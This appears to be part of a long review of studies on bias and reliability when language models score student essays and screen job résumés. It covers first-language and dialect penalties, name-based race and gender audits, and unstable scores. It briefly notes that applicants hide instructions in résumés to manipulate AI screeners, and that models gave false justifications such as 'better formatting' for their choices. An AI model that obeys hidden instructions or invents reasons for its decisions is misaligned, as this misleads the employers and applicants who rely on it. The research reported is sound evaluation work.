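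But bunching should have led GPT-4o to take fewer points from Black students than from white students, if human markers had scored the Black students' essays lower. Human markers did so in the other half of the same collection, where Black students averaged 2.58 and white students 3.10 (Badola, Zhang and Li, 2026, *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-Generated Texts*). Yet GPT-4o took about 0.9 points from both groups. So bunching may not be the whole explanation, and Johnson and Zhang did not find another.

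Earlier automated scorers sometimes erred in the opposite direction. The Hechinger Report describes a 2012 study in which e-rater, an ETS system, gave students from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong higher marks than humans did on TOEFL, ETS's test of English as a foreign language. This was possibly because some students had memorised well-organised paragraphs that human markers noticed were off topic. A later experimental scorer also gave Asian Americans higher marks than humans did for answers about a reading passage. A finding that one scorer marks a group too low is therefore weak evidence that another scorer will do the same.

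### English learners and first languages

The youngest writers in these studies were American third- and fourth-graders, about 40% of them English learners. *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (Huang and Wilson, 2025) compared human scores for 541 of their essays with scores from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and PEG, an older system trained on scored student essays. Huang and Wilson checked fairness only with their best prompt, which contained five scored examples and told the model to act as an experienced marker of essays by this age group.

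Every system agreed less closely with the human markers on English learners' essays. Quadratic weighted kappa fell from 0.74 to 0.67 for GPT-4o, from 0.71 to 0.61 for Claude, from 0.63 to 0.54 for Gemini and from 0.80 to 0.69 for PEG. If the English learners' essays varied less in quality, that could explain part of each drop, because kappa tends to be lower when scores vary less.

On a total score from 6 to 30, PEG's errors were 0.69 points larger for English learners than for other children, while the three language models' errors were no larger for English learners. After the researchers allowed for the human score, though, English-learner status explained a further 1% to 1.6% of the variation in the size of the language models' errors. This effect is real but small, and it doesn't show which group the models favoured, because the measure ignores whether an error is too high or too low.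 PEG agreed best with the human markers overall but still had the largest difference between the groups, so high average agreement doesn't guarantee fairness.

"English learner" also covers people with different first languages. Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, used 12,100 TOEFL essays, 1,100 from speakers of each of 11 languages. Gayed scored them with a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma 3, whose weights had been changed by further training on 480 human-scored essays, so the results may not carry over to a chatbot that is only given a prompt.

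ETS's markers had scored the essays, but the public collection records only whether each score was low, medium or high. Gayed compared the model's scores within each band. In all three bands, the model gave higher scores on average to writers with a European first language (French, German, Italian or Spanish) than to writers with an East Asian one (Chinese, Japanese or Korean). The table gives the average gap on a five-point scale, and the share of each group's essays that the model put in the same band as the human markers.

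| Human band | European lead in the model's scores | Same band, European | Same band, East Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.21 | 48% | 66% |
| Medium | 0.33 | 78% | 90% |
| High | 0.30 | 79% | 56% |

The model scored essays by speakers of European languages higher than those by East Asian writers, which explains why it appears more accurate for East Asian writers in the lower two bands and much less accurate in the top one. It placed many weak essays by European-language speakers in the medium band and rated 44% of the strong East Asian essays below the top band. Overall accuracy would hide this pattern because it was similar for both groups, at 76.5% for German speakers and 79.1% for Japanese speakers.

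German speakers gained the most, followed by French and Hindi speakers. Italian speakers' scores were almost exactly average for their bands, so the division was not neatly between Europe and Asia. Arabic speakers did about as badly as Chinese speakers.

Gayed rules out the explanation that the model favoured the languages it had seen most in fine-tuning. The training essays included 56 by Korean speakers and 52 by Spanish speakers, yet the model marked the Korean speakers down and the Spanish speakers up. Either the model is biased, or the essays by speakers of European languages were better than those by speakers of East Asian languages in the same band. Each band is wide, and 61% of the German speakers' essays were in the top band compared with 17% of the Japanese speakers', so the German speakers' essays in any band were probably nearer its upper edge.

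A rough estimate of this effect assumes that the true scores in each group follow a bell curve that fits the group's share of low, medium and high essays. A perfect scorer would then give the European-language writers a lead of about 0.02 points in the low band, 0.09 in the medium band and 0.21 in the high band. The actual leads were 0.21, 0.33 and 0.30. Luck in the human marks would widen the expected leads a little, because an essay that reached a band by luck is more likely to come from the weaker group. Even so, the width of the bands seems to explain much of the lead among strong essays and little of it among weak ones. The original ETS scores, or a second human marking, would settle how much of the lead the bands explain.

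Gayed also describes a study by Liu, Qi and Lu, who fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on essays from the same collection. Of the four language groups they tested, German speakers again received the highest scores relative to the human marks. Because two different models raised German speakers' scores, the cause is less likely to be a quirk of one model. But both studies used the same collection, so the cause could still lie in the essays or their human marks.

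### Guessing who wrote the essay

A model could infer who the writer is and let that affect the score. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o for this bias in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*. They used about 5,600 argumentative essays, 561 of them by non-native speakers of English, from the same collection of over 25,000 that ETS had used. In separate sessions, GPT-4o scored each essay, guessed the writer's gender, and guessed whether the writer was a native speaker. The scoring prompt contained the rubric and three scored examples.

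GPT-4o gave a definite answer about the writer's gender for only 8% of the essays, and the researchers found little sign of gender bias in its scores. It nearly always gave an answer about the writer's first language. Its scoring errors were on average 0.21 points larger for non-native writers than for native writers when that answer was right, and 0.04 points smaller when it was wrong or missing.

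This could mean that the model recognises non-native writers and then treats them differently, but another explanation fits at least as well. The non-native writers GPT-4o identified were presumably those whose English was most visibly non-native, and the same features could have affected their scores directly. GPT-4o's guesses support this explanation. It was right about writers' first language 82% of the time, but 90% of the writers were native speakers, so always answering "native" would have been right more often. It must have labelled at least 400 native speakers as non-native, perhaps because their writing was weak.

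Yang and colleagues also don't say whether the larger errors were too high or too low. Either is plausible, since GPT-4o marked harshly in the ETS experiment but bunching tends to raise the marks of weak essays. Yang and colleagues report that the earlier Duolingo study found no significant difference in GPT-4's bias by first language or gender.

Models are less accurate at guessing a writer's race than their first language. Badola and colleagues gave GPT-4 and GPT-4o sets of five essays, each set written by students of one racial or ethnic group, and asked the models to pick the group from five options. The models were right about a third of the time, compared with a fifth for random guessing. GPT-4 tended to answer "Asian" and GPT-4o "White", regardless of who wrote the essays. These results make it unlikely that the models identify a student's race from an essay and mark accordingly. However,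 developers also train models to avoid such guesses, so the test may understate what the models can infer, and a phrase more common in one group can affect a model's marks even if the model can't name the group.

A model doesn't have to guess who the student is when the prompt says so. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review of language models in education, describes a test of ChatGPT 3.5 with imaginary eighth-graders of different races, incomes and schools. The model gave lower scores when the prompt mentioned a low-income background or an underperforming public school. Its scores also depended on the order of the prompts within a conversation, as if it were comparing the students. Burleigh and colleagues cite an early finding that ChatGPT gave higher scores to students described as Black or White than to those described as Hispanic or without a race. ChatGPT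 3.5 is several generations old, and researchers have studied stated identity much more in hiring, by swapping names on résumés. But the tests show that a remark such as "this is from my remedial class" could affect a mark even if the essay contains no clues about the student.

### Penalties for style

A model could also mark a group down without identifying who is writing, by penalising features of style that the group uses more. The clearest test is a paired audit that changes an answer's style but not its content.

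In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote good answers to 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They made three altered versions of every answer, one with grammar and spelling mistakes, one in slang and one in phrasing typical of non-native speakers, such as "2x is becoming 8". Two downloadable models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, scored all the versions from 1 to 10, with instructions to judge only the content and not to penalise grammar, informal language or non-standard English.

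Nearly all of the penalty fell on the essays, where both models took points off for every kind of change:

| Change to the essay | Points lost, Llama | Points lost, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar and spelling mistakes | 0.60 | 0.30 |

In programming, the penalties were close to zero. In mathematics, the only statistically significant penalty was Qwen's deduction of 0.4 points for non-native phrasing. One such result among the twelve comparisons outside the essays could easily be due to chance.

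Jadhav and colleagues attribute this difference to subjectivity. A model can check that *x* = 4 however the student writes it, but it has to judge the quality of an argument, and style can influence that judgement. This explanation is plausible, but the mathematics answers were all essentially correct, so the experiment doesn't show whether style affects how much credit a model gives a half-right solution. Teachers who give marks for working therefore can't assume that mathematics grading is free of this bias.

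The essay result depends on the slang version of an essay making the same argument as well as the original, and no outside reader checked this. Slang can blur a claim, and a fair marker might take marks off for that. Blurred meaning is less likely to explain the penalty for non-native phrasing, which usually leaves the meaning clear. The researchers also invented all the answers, so the size of the penalty for real second-language students is unknown. Real students make fewer or different mistakes, and their essays also vary in quality for other reasons.

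Recent studies outside grading have also found dialect bias. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six models all preferred to continue a text in Standard American English even when it had begun in African American English, and that the dialect's syntax triggered this more strongly than its other features. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), models rated the writers of tweets from 1 to 5 on various traits. They more often gave writers of African American English low ratings on positive traits and high ratings on negative ones. The bias grew when a model saw the two dialects side by side, which is a reason to check for dialect bias in comparative judgement.

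Neither experiment involved a rubric or a student's essay, and people write school essays differently from tweets. The results make a dialect penalty in grading likely enough to test for, but they don't show how large it would be.

### When the rubric rewards style

Sometimes the rubric itself penalizes limited English. The rubric in Huang and Wilson's study awarded up to five points for each of six traits, four of which were about language (style, sentence fluency, word choice and conventions). A nine-year-old with excellent ideas but limited English would lose points on those four traits under any marker who followed the instructions. Comparing the model with human markers would not reveal this penalty, because both would be applying the same rubric.

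Kunievsky and Pertusi found that style accounted for about 0.17 points (26%) of the 0.67-point gap between richer and poorer students in scores given by people. Its share rose from around 25% in grade 6 to over 40% in grade 11.

Whether this is unfair depends on the purpose of the test. TOEFL measures English, so weaker English should get a lower score. On a history question, the same deduction would penalise students for something the teacher may not have meant to test. The teacher has to decide how much style should count before judging whether a model marks it too harshly.

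Giving language its own line in the rubric may not stop it from affecting the other marks. In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) examined the internal calculations of 25 small downloadable models as they scored answers from a Taiwanese test of academic English. They took good answers and made a version of each that was worse in one respect, such as grammar or vocabulary. They used the resulting differences in the models' internal numbers to work out an adjustment for each trait, then applied these adjustments while a model was scoring.

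The grammar adjustment changed the score of an answer with damaged grammar only slightly more than the vocabulary adjustment did. The advantage of using the matching adjustment was about 2% of the effect, and it should have been much larger if the traits worked as separate controls. In these models, grammar and vocabulary acted mostly through one general measure of quality, as they may also do in human markers who let an overall impression influence every mark. None of the 25 models had been through post-training, and all were far smaller than the models behind popular chatbots, which may separate the traits better. If the larger models don't, a second-language student's grammar mistakes could lower the mark for ideas as well as the mark for grammar.

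## Screening applications: ways to question a résumé and how they fail

Teachers who give a model an essay nearly always want a score. Employers can ask for a score too, or they can ask whether an applicant should advance, which of two applicants is better, or what a résumé contains. The same applicant can do well or badly depending on which question the employer asks.

Suppose a bus company advertises for a payroll administrator with three years' payroll experience, a bookkeeping certificate and knowledge of the payroll program Sage. One of the 400 applicants, Ruth Hale, has the certificate and has spent four years as a wages clerk at a hospital, paying 900 shift workers, but she used Xero instead of Sage. A payroll manager might well interview her, since someone who knows one payroll program can usually learn another.

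### Five ways to ask about one résumé

The method that takes the least compute ranks applicants by how closely each résumé's embedding matches the advert's. Hale's résumé might have a cosine similarity of 0.71 and rank 60th. A good embedding places "wages clerk" near "payroll administrator", so this method can find résumés that a search for the word "payroll" would miss. But the cosine measures overall similarity and does not check each requirement. Hale's lack of Sage experience hardly changes her score, and a salesperson who sells payroll software to bus companies might rank above her. The score also comes without an explanation, and no particular value means "qualified".

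The company could instead ask a chat model for a yes or no. If the answer for Hale is "no", the recruiter can act on it at once but can't tell whether Hale narrowly missed or fell far short. The recruiter also can't control how many of the 400 get a "yes". Unless the prompt states whether Sage is essential, the answer also depends on how strictly the model interprets the advert.

That guess can be too strict. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* (2026) investigated the recruitment platforms Manatal and Talenteria. Talenteria let employers set "knockout" questions, whose answers could disqualify an applicant automatically. The researchers asked which programming languages the applicant knew, and entered Java, C++, C#, Python and JavaScript as the expected answer. Their test applicant named Rust, JavaScript, C++, Python and SQL, and got one star out of four and the verdict "No match".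 Talenteria (2026) replied that these questions are for strict requirements, such as a licence or the right to work in a country. The setup page did not include this explanation during the tests, according to Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026).

A rating keeps more information than a yes or no. The prompt in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) defines 10 as a very close match in all key areas, 7 as a strong match in most, 5 as meeting some key requirements and 1 as little or no match. Hale would probably get a 7. The employer can look at all 400 ratings before choosing a cutoff. But models tend to give many applicants the same score, so a hundred others may also have a 7, and moving the cutoff by one point could change the shortlist from 40 people to 140. Cost is rarely an obstacle. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg,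 Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) reports about $10.50 per thousand résumés for GPT-4o, which would be roughly $4 for the bus company.

Comparing applicants with each other can separate people who have the same rating. If Hale's rival knows Sage but has only two years' experience, the model has to weigh one gap against the other. Comparing every pair among 400 applicants takes 400 × 399 / 2 = 79,800 comparisons. A standard sorting method needs only about 3,000, but Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, point out that this method relies on consistent choices. If the model prefers Hale to a second applicant, the second to a third and the third to Hale, no order fits all three choices, and the result depends on which pairs the software compares. Ranking also produces a top ten even when none of those applicants can do the job.

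The model can also collect facts and leave the decision to a person. For Hale, it might return "payroll experience: 4 years; certificate: yes; Sage: not mentioned; other payroll software: Xero". The recruiter can check each entry against the résumé and decide whether Xero is an acceptable substitute. This method takes the most human time, and the recruiter sees only the facts the form covers. If the form has no line for shift work, the recruiter won't see that Hale has paid 900 shift workers, which a bus company ought to value. A written summary may include such facts, but the model then chooses what to emphasise.

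### Whether a high score means a better applicant

A screener should at least prefer the better of two applicants when one is plainly better. Castleman and colleagues built such pairs from 186 real job adverts. They had models write résumés that met every requirement, then made a second version of each by removing one to three required qualifications or adding one to three preferred ones. Nine models could pick either résumé or decline to choose. The table shows how often five of them picked the better one. Each range covers two sets of résumés, one written by Claude and one by Gemini.

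| Model | One qualification apart | Three apart |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% |

The best models seldom missed a large difference, but they failed on 7% to 18% of the small ones. In most of these failures, the model chose neither applicant, and it rarely picked the weaker one. Choosing neither is useful if a recruiter then looks at the pair, but many hiring systems force a choice. Some explanations were also false. When two applicants were equally qualified, a model might justify its choice by citing "better formatting", although the résumés had similar formatting.

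Accuracy was about 9 percentage points lower on real résumés from a Reddit forum. The test also leaves out applicants like Hale, who lacks one thing on the list but may be stronger in others. The test is basic, so newer models may pass it easily, and passing wouldn't show that they choose better workers.

*Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) audited eight AI platforms and found that several seemed relatively unbiased only because they could not tell relevant experience from irrelevant experience.

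Anzenberg and colleagues compared nine general-purpose models with Match Score, a scorer that the hiring-software company Eightfold trained on past hiring data. All four authors work for Eightfold, which sells it. They used about 10,000 real applications from 2023 and 2024, with names and contact details removed, and counted applicants as successful if they reached at least an on-site interview.

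The main measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful applicant scores higher than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Guessing gives 0.5. Match Score reached 0.85, compared with 0.74 to 0.77 for the general-purpose models. Its selection rates were also more even across racial groups. The lowest group's rate was 96% of the highest group's, while for the other models it was 64% to 81%.

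This comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of a scorer trained for the task. Match Score was trained on employers' past decisions and tested on more decisions of the same kind, while the other models had only a prompt. Recruiters may also have seen applicants' Match Scores before deciding whom to interview, in which case the scores helped produce the outcomes they predicted. The gap nearly vanished when the researchers selected everyone at or above each model's median score. Match Score then had an F1 of 0.753 and GPT-4.1 had 0.749, where F1 combines the share of selected applicants who were successful with the share of successful applicants who were selected. An employer who only wanted to reject the lower-scoring half would have done about equally well with either model.

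An interview or a job offer still reflects only an employer's opinion of an applicant. Evidence on applicants' later job performance is scarce, and the best available concerns human recruiters. *Resumes for Selection* (Zhang, Roth and colleagues, 2025) compared recruiters' ratings of résumés with later job performance and staff turnover for 40 nurses in the United States and 204 salespeople in China. The correlations were around 0.04 to 0.07, too low to distinguish from zero, and giving the ratings more structure did not help. Samples this small could hide a modest relationship, especially because performance can be measured only for people who were hired. But the study also found that résumés contain little information about how well people did their previous jobs, which leaves a model little of that information to score. A model that agrees with recruiters, or predicts whom they will interview,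 may therefore be no better than they are at finding good workers.

Two randomised experiments on the recruitment platform micro1 also suggest that résumés are weak evidence. In the first, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025, *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*) gave some recruiters only applicants' résumés and a keyword-based résumé score. Other recruiters also saw reports on interviews conducted by an AI system. A hiring manager then interviewed all the shortlisted applicants without knowing how they had been selected. The manager passed 29% of those chosen from résumés alone and 46% of those chosen with the interview reports as well. The second experiment found a similar but less certain difference.

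In the platform's past data, résumés and other conventional information predicted the final interview result with an AUC of 0.78 for experienced applicants but only 0.62 for junior ones. Yet employers told the ICO that early-career jobs are among those for which they mostly use automated screening. Two of the four authors work for micro1, and they had no data on job performance either. The AI interview provided extra information, but three-quarters of the applicants invited to it did not complete it.

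### One résumé, several scores

Even if résumé scores predict something on average, an individual applicant's score can depend on luck. In January and February 2026, two Privacy International staff members wrote plain CVs, one for a legal officer job and one for a technologist job, and submitted each CV to ten identical listings on each of two platforms. On one platform, Talenteria, the legal officer CV's scores ranged from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10. When the researchers set the platform to reject anyone below 6, two of the ten legal officer applications fell below that cutoff.

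The software then failed to apply its own rule. It left both of those applications unsorted, along with one that had scored 7. It rejected two of the technologist applications that had scored 2.83 but left others with that score in place. Manatal's scores also varied. One CV written by ChatGPT got both 55% and 78% for the same job.

These tests covered two people's CVs on free trials, so they can't show how common such differences are. Talenteria told Privacy International that it was using GPT-4-generation models at the time and has since moved to the GPT-5 family. It has also made its criteria more specific and now lets recruiters override a score. It gave no figures on whether its scores are now steadier. Manatal did not reply.

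Suppose Hale's rating varies from run to run around an average of 6.4, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the cutoff is 6. If the ratings follow a bell curve, she fails 21% of the time. Averaging five independent runs reduces the standard deviation to 0.5/√5, or 0.22, and she then fails about 4% of the time.

Changing the model can shift every applicant's score at once. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three models reached different final judgements on 39% of résumés, and GPT-5.1 gave higher average scores than the newer GPT-5.2. A cutoff that suited GPT-5.1 would reject more people under GPT-5.2. Talenteria releases a new version about once a month, sometimes with a new model, so two people who apply for the same job a week apart may face different standards. Varshney and Ganuthula (2025) found in *Signal or Noise?* that average scores also sometimes shifted when the prompt described the employer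 as a multinational or a startup. Some of that may be reasonable, because the two kinds of company may need different people.

The form of a résumé can also change the outcome. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) invented 102 applicants for 17 occupations and presented each one's qualifications in five ways. The original used bullet points. Of the other four versions, one was wordier, one was written in paragraphs, one was polished to read like AI prose, and one was jumbled, as text can be when software extracts it from a file. Six small downloadable models scored every version separately, and the researchers checked which applicant in each pair scored higher.

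Changing both résumés in a pair to the same new form altered the result in 29% to 46% of comparisons, depending on the model. These figures somewhat overstate the problem because a tie that became a narrow win counted as a change, and the applicants in about one pair in five were equally qualified. For the one model with a published breakdown, jumbled text caused the most changes, so an employer should check what the software has extracted before blaming the model or the applicant. Keyword matching was far more stable, with changes in 4% to 5% of comparisons, but it put the stronger applicant ahead less than half the time, while the best language model did so 78% of the time. The tests did not include any large commercial models, which may be less sensitive to presentation.

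When a prompt contains several résumés, a model may also favour the first or last applicant, regardless of their qualifications. If the software lists applicants alphabetically, the same names benefit every time. Castleman and colleagues put each pair in random order, which keeps position from skewing an average but doesn't help a particular applicant who is put in the less favoured position. An employer can repeat the comparison in the opposite order. If the model picks Hale only when she comes first, it doesn't reliably prefer her. Rating each résumé in a separate chat avoids the problem but gives up the direct comparison.

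### Résumés that AI writes

Many applicants now use a chatbot to write or polish their résumés, which can raise their scores. Privacy International's two testers each gave ChatGPT their previous jobs and the full job advert and asked it for a CV. Both platforms scored these CVs higher than the testers' own, even though ChatGPT had left gaps for the applicant to fill in. The education section of the technologist's CV contained only a placeholder for a degree, subject and institution.

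Talenteria denies that it favours AI writing as such. It says that a CV closely tailored to an advert contains more of the advert's words and so looks like a better match. This could explain the whole result, because the testers' own CVs were bare and untailored.

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) is a controlled study that separates the two explanations better. It used 2,245 résumés that people had written before chatbots were common. Several models each wrote a new opening summary for every résumé, based on the rest of its text. Each model then compared its own summary with the human one and chose the one it judged stronger. No job advert was involved, so tailoring to one could not explain a model's choice.

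After the researchers adjusted for length, style and similarity to the rest of the résumé, the larger models had a self-preference of 67% to 82%. This figure is the difference between two probabilities, so GPT-4o, at 82%, would choose its own summary 91% of the time and the human one 9%. Three models also chose their own summaries even when human readers preferred the human version. The adjustment may not have removed every difference in quality, because human summaries ran from 3 to 1,216 words, while the researchers told the models to stay within the middle half of those lengths. But the preference persisted when the models only revised the applicant's own text, which is closer to what many applicants do.

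"Self-preference" may not be the best name for this bias. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own, and models generally preferred AI text to human text more strongly and consistently than they preferred one model's text to another's. An applicant may therefore benefit from using any strong model, even if the employer uses a different one.

To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues asked models to choose four finalists from each group of ten résumés, which included a human and an AI version for each of five people. The AI versions were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist, depending on the occupation, with the largest advantage in fields such as sales and accounting. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the choices between pairs used only the summaries, so the effect on a complete application to a current system could be smaller.

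The researchers tried two remedies. Telling the model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text cut GPT-4o's preference from 82% to 61% and Llama 3.3's from 79% to 30%. Adding two very small models and taking a majority vote cut the preference to 30% or less for all three models tested. The vote may reduce accuracy, because the small models can outvote the large one. One of them, Llama 3.2 3B, ranked the stronger applicant higher only 55% of the time in Chen and Xiao's test.

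Some applicants go further and try to manipulate screeners with instructions hidden in text that a human reader won't notice.

### Summaries for someone else to judge

An employer who distrusts the scores might have a model summarise each résumé and leave the judging to a recruiter or a second model. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) generated 982,656 such summaries with four models. They built 1,073 artificial résumés, matched them with real job adverts, and tested each résumé under eight names, typical of men and women from four racial or ethnic groups. The first three sentences of each summary had to report facts from the résumé, and the fourth had to explain how the applicant's experience suited the job.

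The facts and the average tone stayed largely the same whatever the name. The differences were in the fourth sentence, mostly in a minority of cases. For a chief executive job, Llama described an applicant under one name as having "the ability to direct staff". Under another name, it described the same applicant as offering "staff management, organizational development, and fiscal accountability", which sounds more like a record of doing the work.

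Models can vary their wording even when the name stays the same, so the researchers ran every summary twice to measure this variation. They counted how often changing the name altered the fourth sentence by more than the 95th percentile of the differences between reruns. This happened more often than rerunning alone would explain in the three downloadable models, but barely more often in GPT-4o-mini.

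GPT-4o-mini and Gemma rated applicants' fit for the job from 1 to 10, to test whether the wording affected decisions. The table shows how often two versions of the same applicant, with different names, would fall on opposite sides of a cutoff of 6. Gemma wrote the summaries.

| What the judging model read | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Gemma as judge |
|---|---|---|
| The résumé | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Only the fourth sentence | 8.8% | 10.2% |
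| The whole summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

Some groups scored slightly higher than others on average when the judges read the résumé itself. Those differences almost disappeared when the judges read only the fourth sentence, but individual results became less stable. Auditors comparing group averages would have found almost nothing wrong, even though a particular applicant could still have lost the interview under a different name.

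Ratings of the whole summary were about as stable as ratings of the résumé in most cases, presumably because the facts steadied the judgement. The exception was the tenth of applicants whose fourth sentence varied most. Their whole-summary ratings differed by two points or more across the eight names 15% of the time, compared with 7% for ratings of the résumé.

Names were probably not the main cause of this instability. Of the cases in which a new name sharply changed the fourth sentence, 72% to 88% also changed sharply in a rerun with the same name. The model's descriptions of applicants seem to be unstable for some combinations of résumé and job, and a new name is one of several things that can change them. Employers can easily check for this without knowing anyone's race or gender by summarising each résumé twice and having a person read those whose summaries differ.

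The study used artificial résumés, fairly small models and no human recruiters, so it doesn't show how much the wording would sway a person. But it does support asking for facts and evaluation separately, since the facts were steadier than the evaluations and a recruiter can check them. In Hale's case, the model would list her four years of payroll work, her certificate and her experience with Xero, and the payroll manager would decide whether she suits the job.

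## Race, gender and age in résumé screening

Most audits of language models copy an older method from economics, in which researchers send fictitious applications to employers. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, answered job adverts in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés, some with names typical of white Americans and others with names typical of Black Americans. Employers called back about 6.5% of the applicants with Black names and 9.7% of those with white names. The difference between the two rates, here 3.2 percentage points, is called the callback gap.

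Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) ran a much larger version in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large US Employers*, sending about 83,000 applications to 108 big American companies. Employers contacted applicants with white names 2.1 percentage points more often than those with Black names, or 1.6 points more often when comparing applications for the same occupation at the same employer. The racial gap varied widely between companies, and some had hardly any. The average gap between men and women was close to zero because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

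### The first tests of language models

Some early tests found a consistent preference for white names. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) put names typical of Black and white men and women on real résumés, then had three embedding models rank the résumés by similarity to a job description. The models favored white names in 85.1% of the tests and women's names in 11.1%. These figures count statistical tests, not applicants, so they measure how consistent the preference was, not how large. A small advantage in nearly every occupation could produce the same 85.1%.

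Chat models gave less consistent results. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes a 2023 study by Veldanda and colleagues that found no detectable bias by race or gender in a few models. Gao, Jiang and Yan point out that the study's résumés differed in education and experience as well as in name, which makes a small effect of the name hard to detect.

Other researchers soon found gaps opposite to Wilson and Caliskan's. In *Auditing large language models*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues had models rate applicants for teaching jobs in an American school district, altering the applications to suggest different races and genders. The models slightly favoured women and non-white applicants, even when the researchers varied the experiment. *JobFair* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) also reported a "reverse" gender bias in résumé scores.

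An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had OpenAI's GPT score about 361,000 résumés with race and gender assigned at random. It scored women higher than men with similar qualifications, but scored Black men lower than comparable white men. At a fixed cutoff, the differences could change an applicant's chance of being hired by one or two percentage points. The team later extended the study to five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) concludes that employers need to examine race and gender together. An audit that compared all Black applicants with all white applicants could miss the penalty for Black men, because Black women's higher scores would offset it.

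### Fourteen models and one test

These studies used different models, résumés and prompts, so their results are hard to compare. Gao and colleagues gave fourteen models the same test. They took about 6,000 real adverts for entry-level jobs in the United States and made four pairs of applicants for each, which gave 24,024 pairs per model. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a typically white name and the other a typically Black one. The researchers prompted each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview. A similar test of gender used thirteen of the models and 48,048 pairs.

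Only pairs in which the two applicants get different answers contribute to the gap:

callback gap = (pairs where only the white name got a "yes" − pairs where only the Black name did) / all pairs

For GPT-3.5-turbo, the gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names. In the table, a minus sign means the gap favours Black or female names, and italics mark gaps too small to distinguish from zero. The last column is the share of race-test pairs that got one "yes" and one "no".

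| Model | White lead | Male lead | Split decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 | 1.92 | 5.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | *−0.35* | −5.80 | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.61 | −1.85 | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −3.01 | −0.84 | 15.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 | −0.41 | 4.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | *−0.16* | −0.53 | 3.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | *−0.03* | 8.1% |
| GPT-oss-120b | *−0.16* | −0.68 | 11.7% |
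| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 | 9.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.40 | not tested | 6.9% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | −1.04 | −0.63 | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | *−0.14* | *0.11* | 7.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 | 2.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 | −0.67 | 5.9% |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was the only model to favour white names and the only one to favour men. Every later model had either no clear gap or a gap in the opposite direction. Three of the smallest gaps (Gemini's and Grok's on race and Gemma's on gender) could be due to chance, given how many tests the researchers ran. But the general pattern is too consistent to be due to chance, and most of the later models' gaps are smaller than GPT-3.5-turbo's.

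The gap for GPT-3.5-turbo is similar to the one Kline and colleagues found among human employers, but the model was much more lenient. It accepted 91% of applicants, rejecting about 8% of those with white names and 10% of those with Black names. That left few borderline cases in which a name could matter, and nobody knows how large the gap would have been if the model had accepted only the best tenth.

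GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no clear gap on either race or gender, but names could still have affected individual decisions. In 7.4% of the race pairs, it advanced one applicant and rejected the other, a larger share than for GPT-3.5-turbo. It favoured the white name in 871 of these pairs and the Black name in 904, so the differences nearly cancelled out in the average.

Some of the split decisions may have nothing to do with names. The researchers set the temperature to zero and assumed that repeated runs would give the same answers, but GPT-5.4 wasn't fully consistent at that setting in the OpRaise study.

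Gao and colleagues suggest that developers first trained models out of favouring white names, went too far, and then moved toward neutrality. OpenAI's three commercial models fit this account, going from 2.12 to −0.61 to −0.14. Other companies' models fit it less well. For example, GLM-5.1, the newest model tested, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black names. The evidence that older models favoured white applicants also comes from a single 2023 model. Most of the commercial models were small, cheap versions, and the researchers turned off the GPT-5 model's reasoning, so the full-size models that employers can buy might behave differently.

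GPT-oss-120b output "yes" for 13% of applicants in the study's race test and 45% in its gender test, although the prompt was the same and the applicants were created in much the same way. Until someone explains the difference, this model's results deserve less trust than the other models' results.

### Older applicants

Gao and colleagues gave the applicants in each pair the same age. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, varied age along with race and gender, and also tested whether the biases came from pre-training or post-training. They chose ten downloadable models from 2025 or later that were available in both a base version (pre-training only) and a post-trained version.

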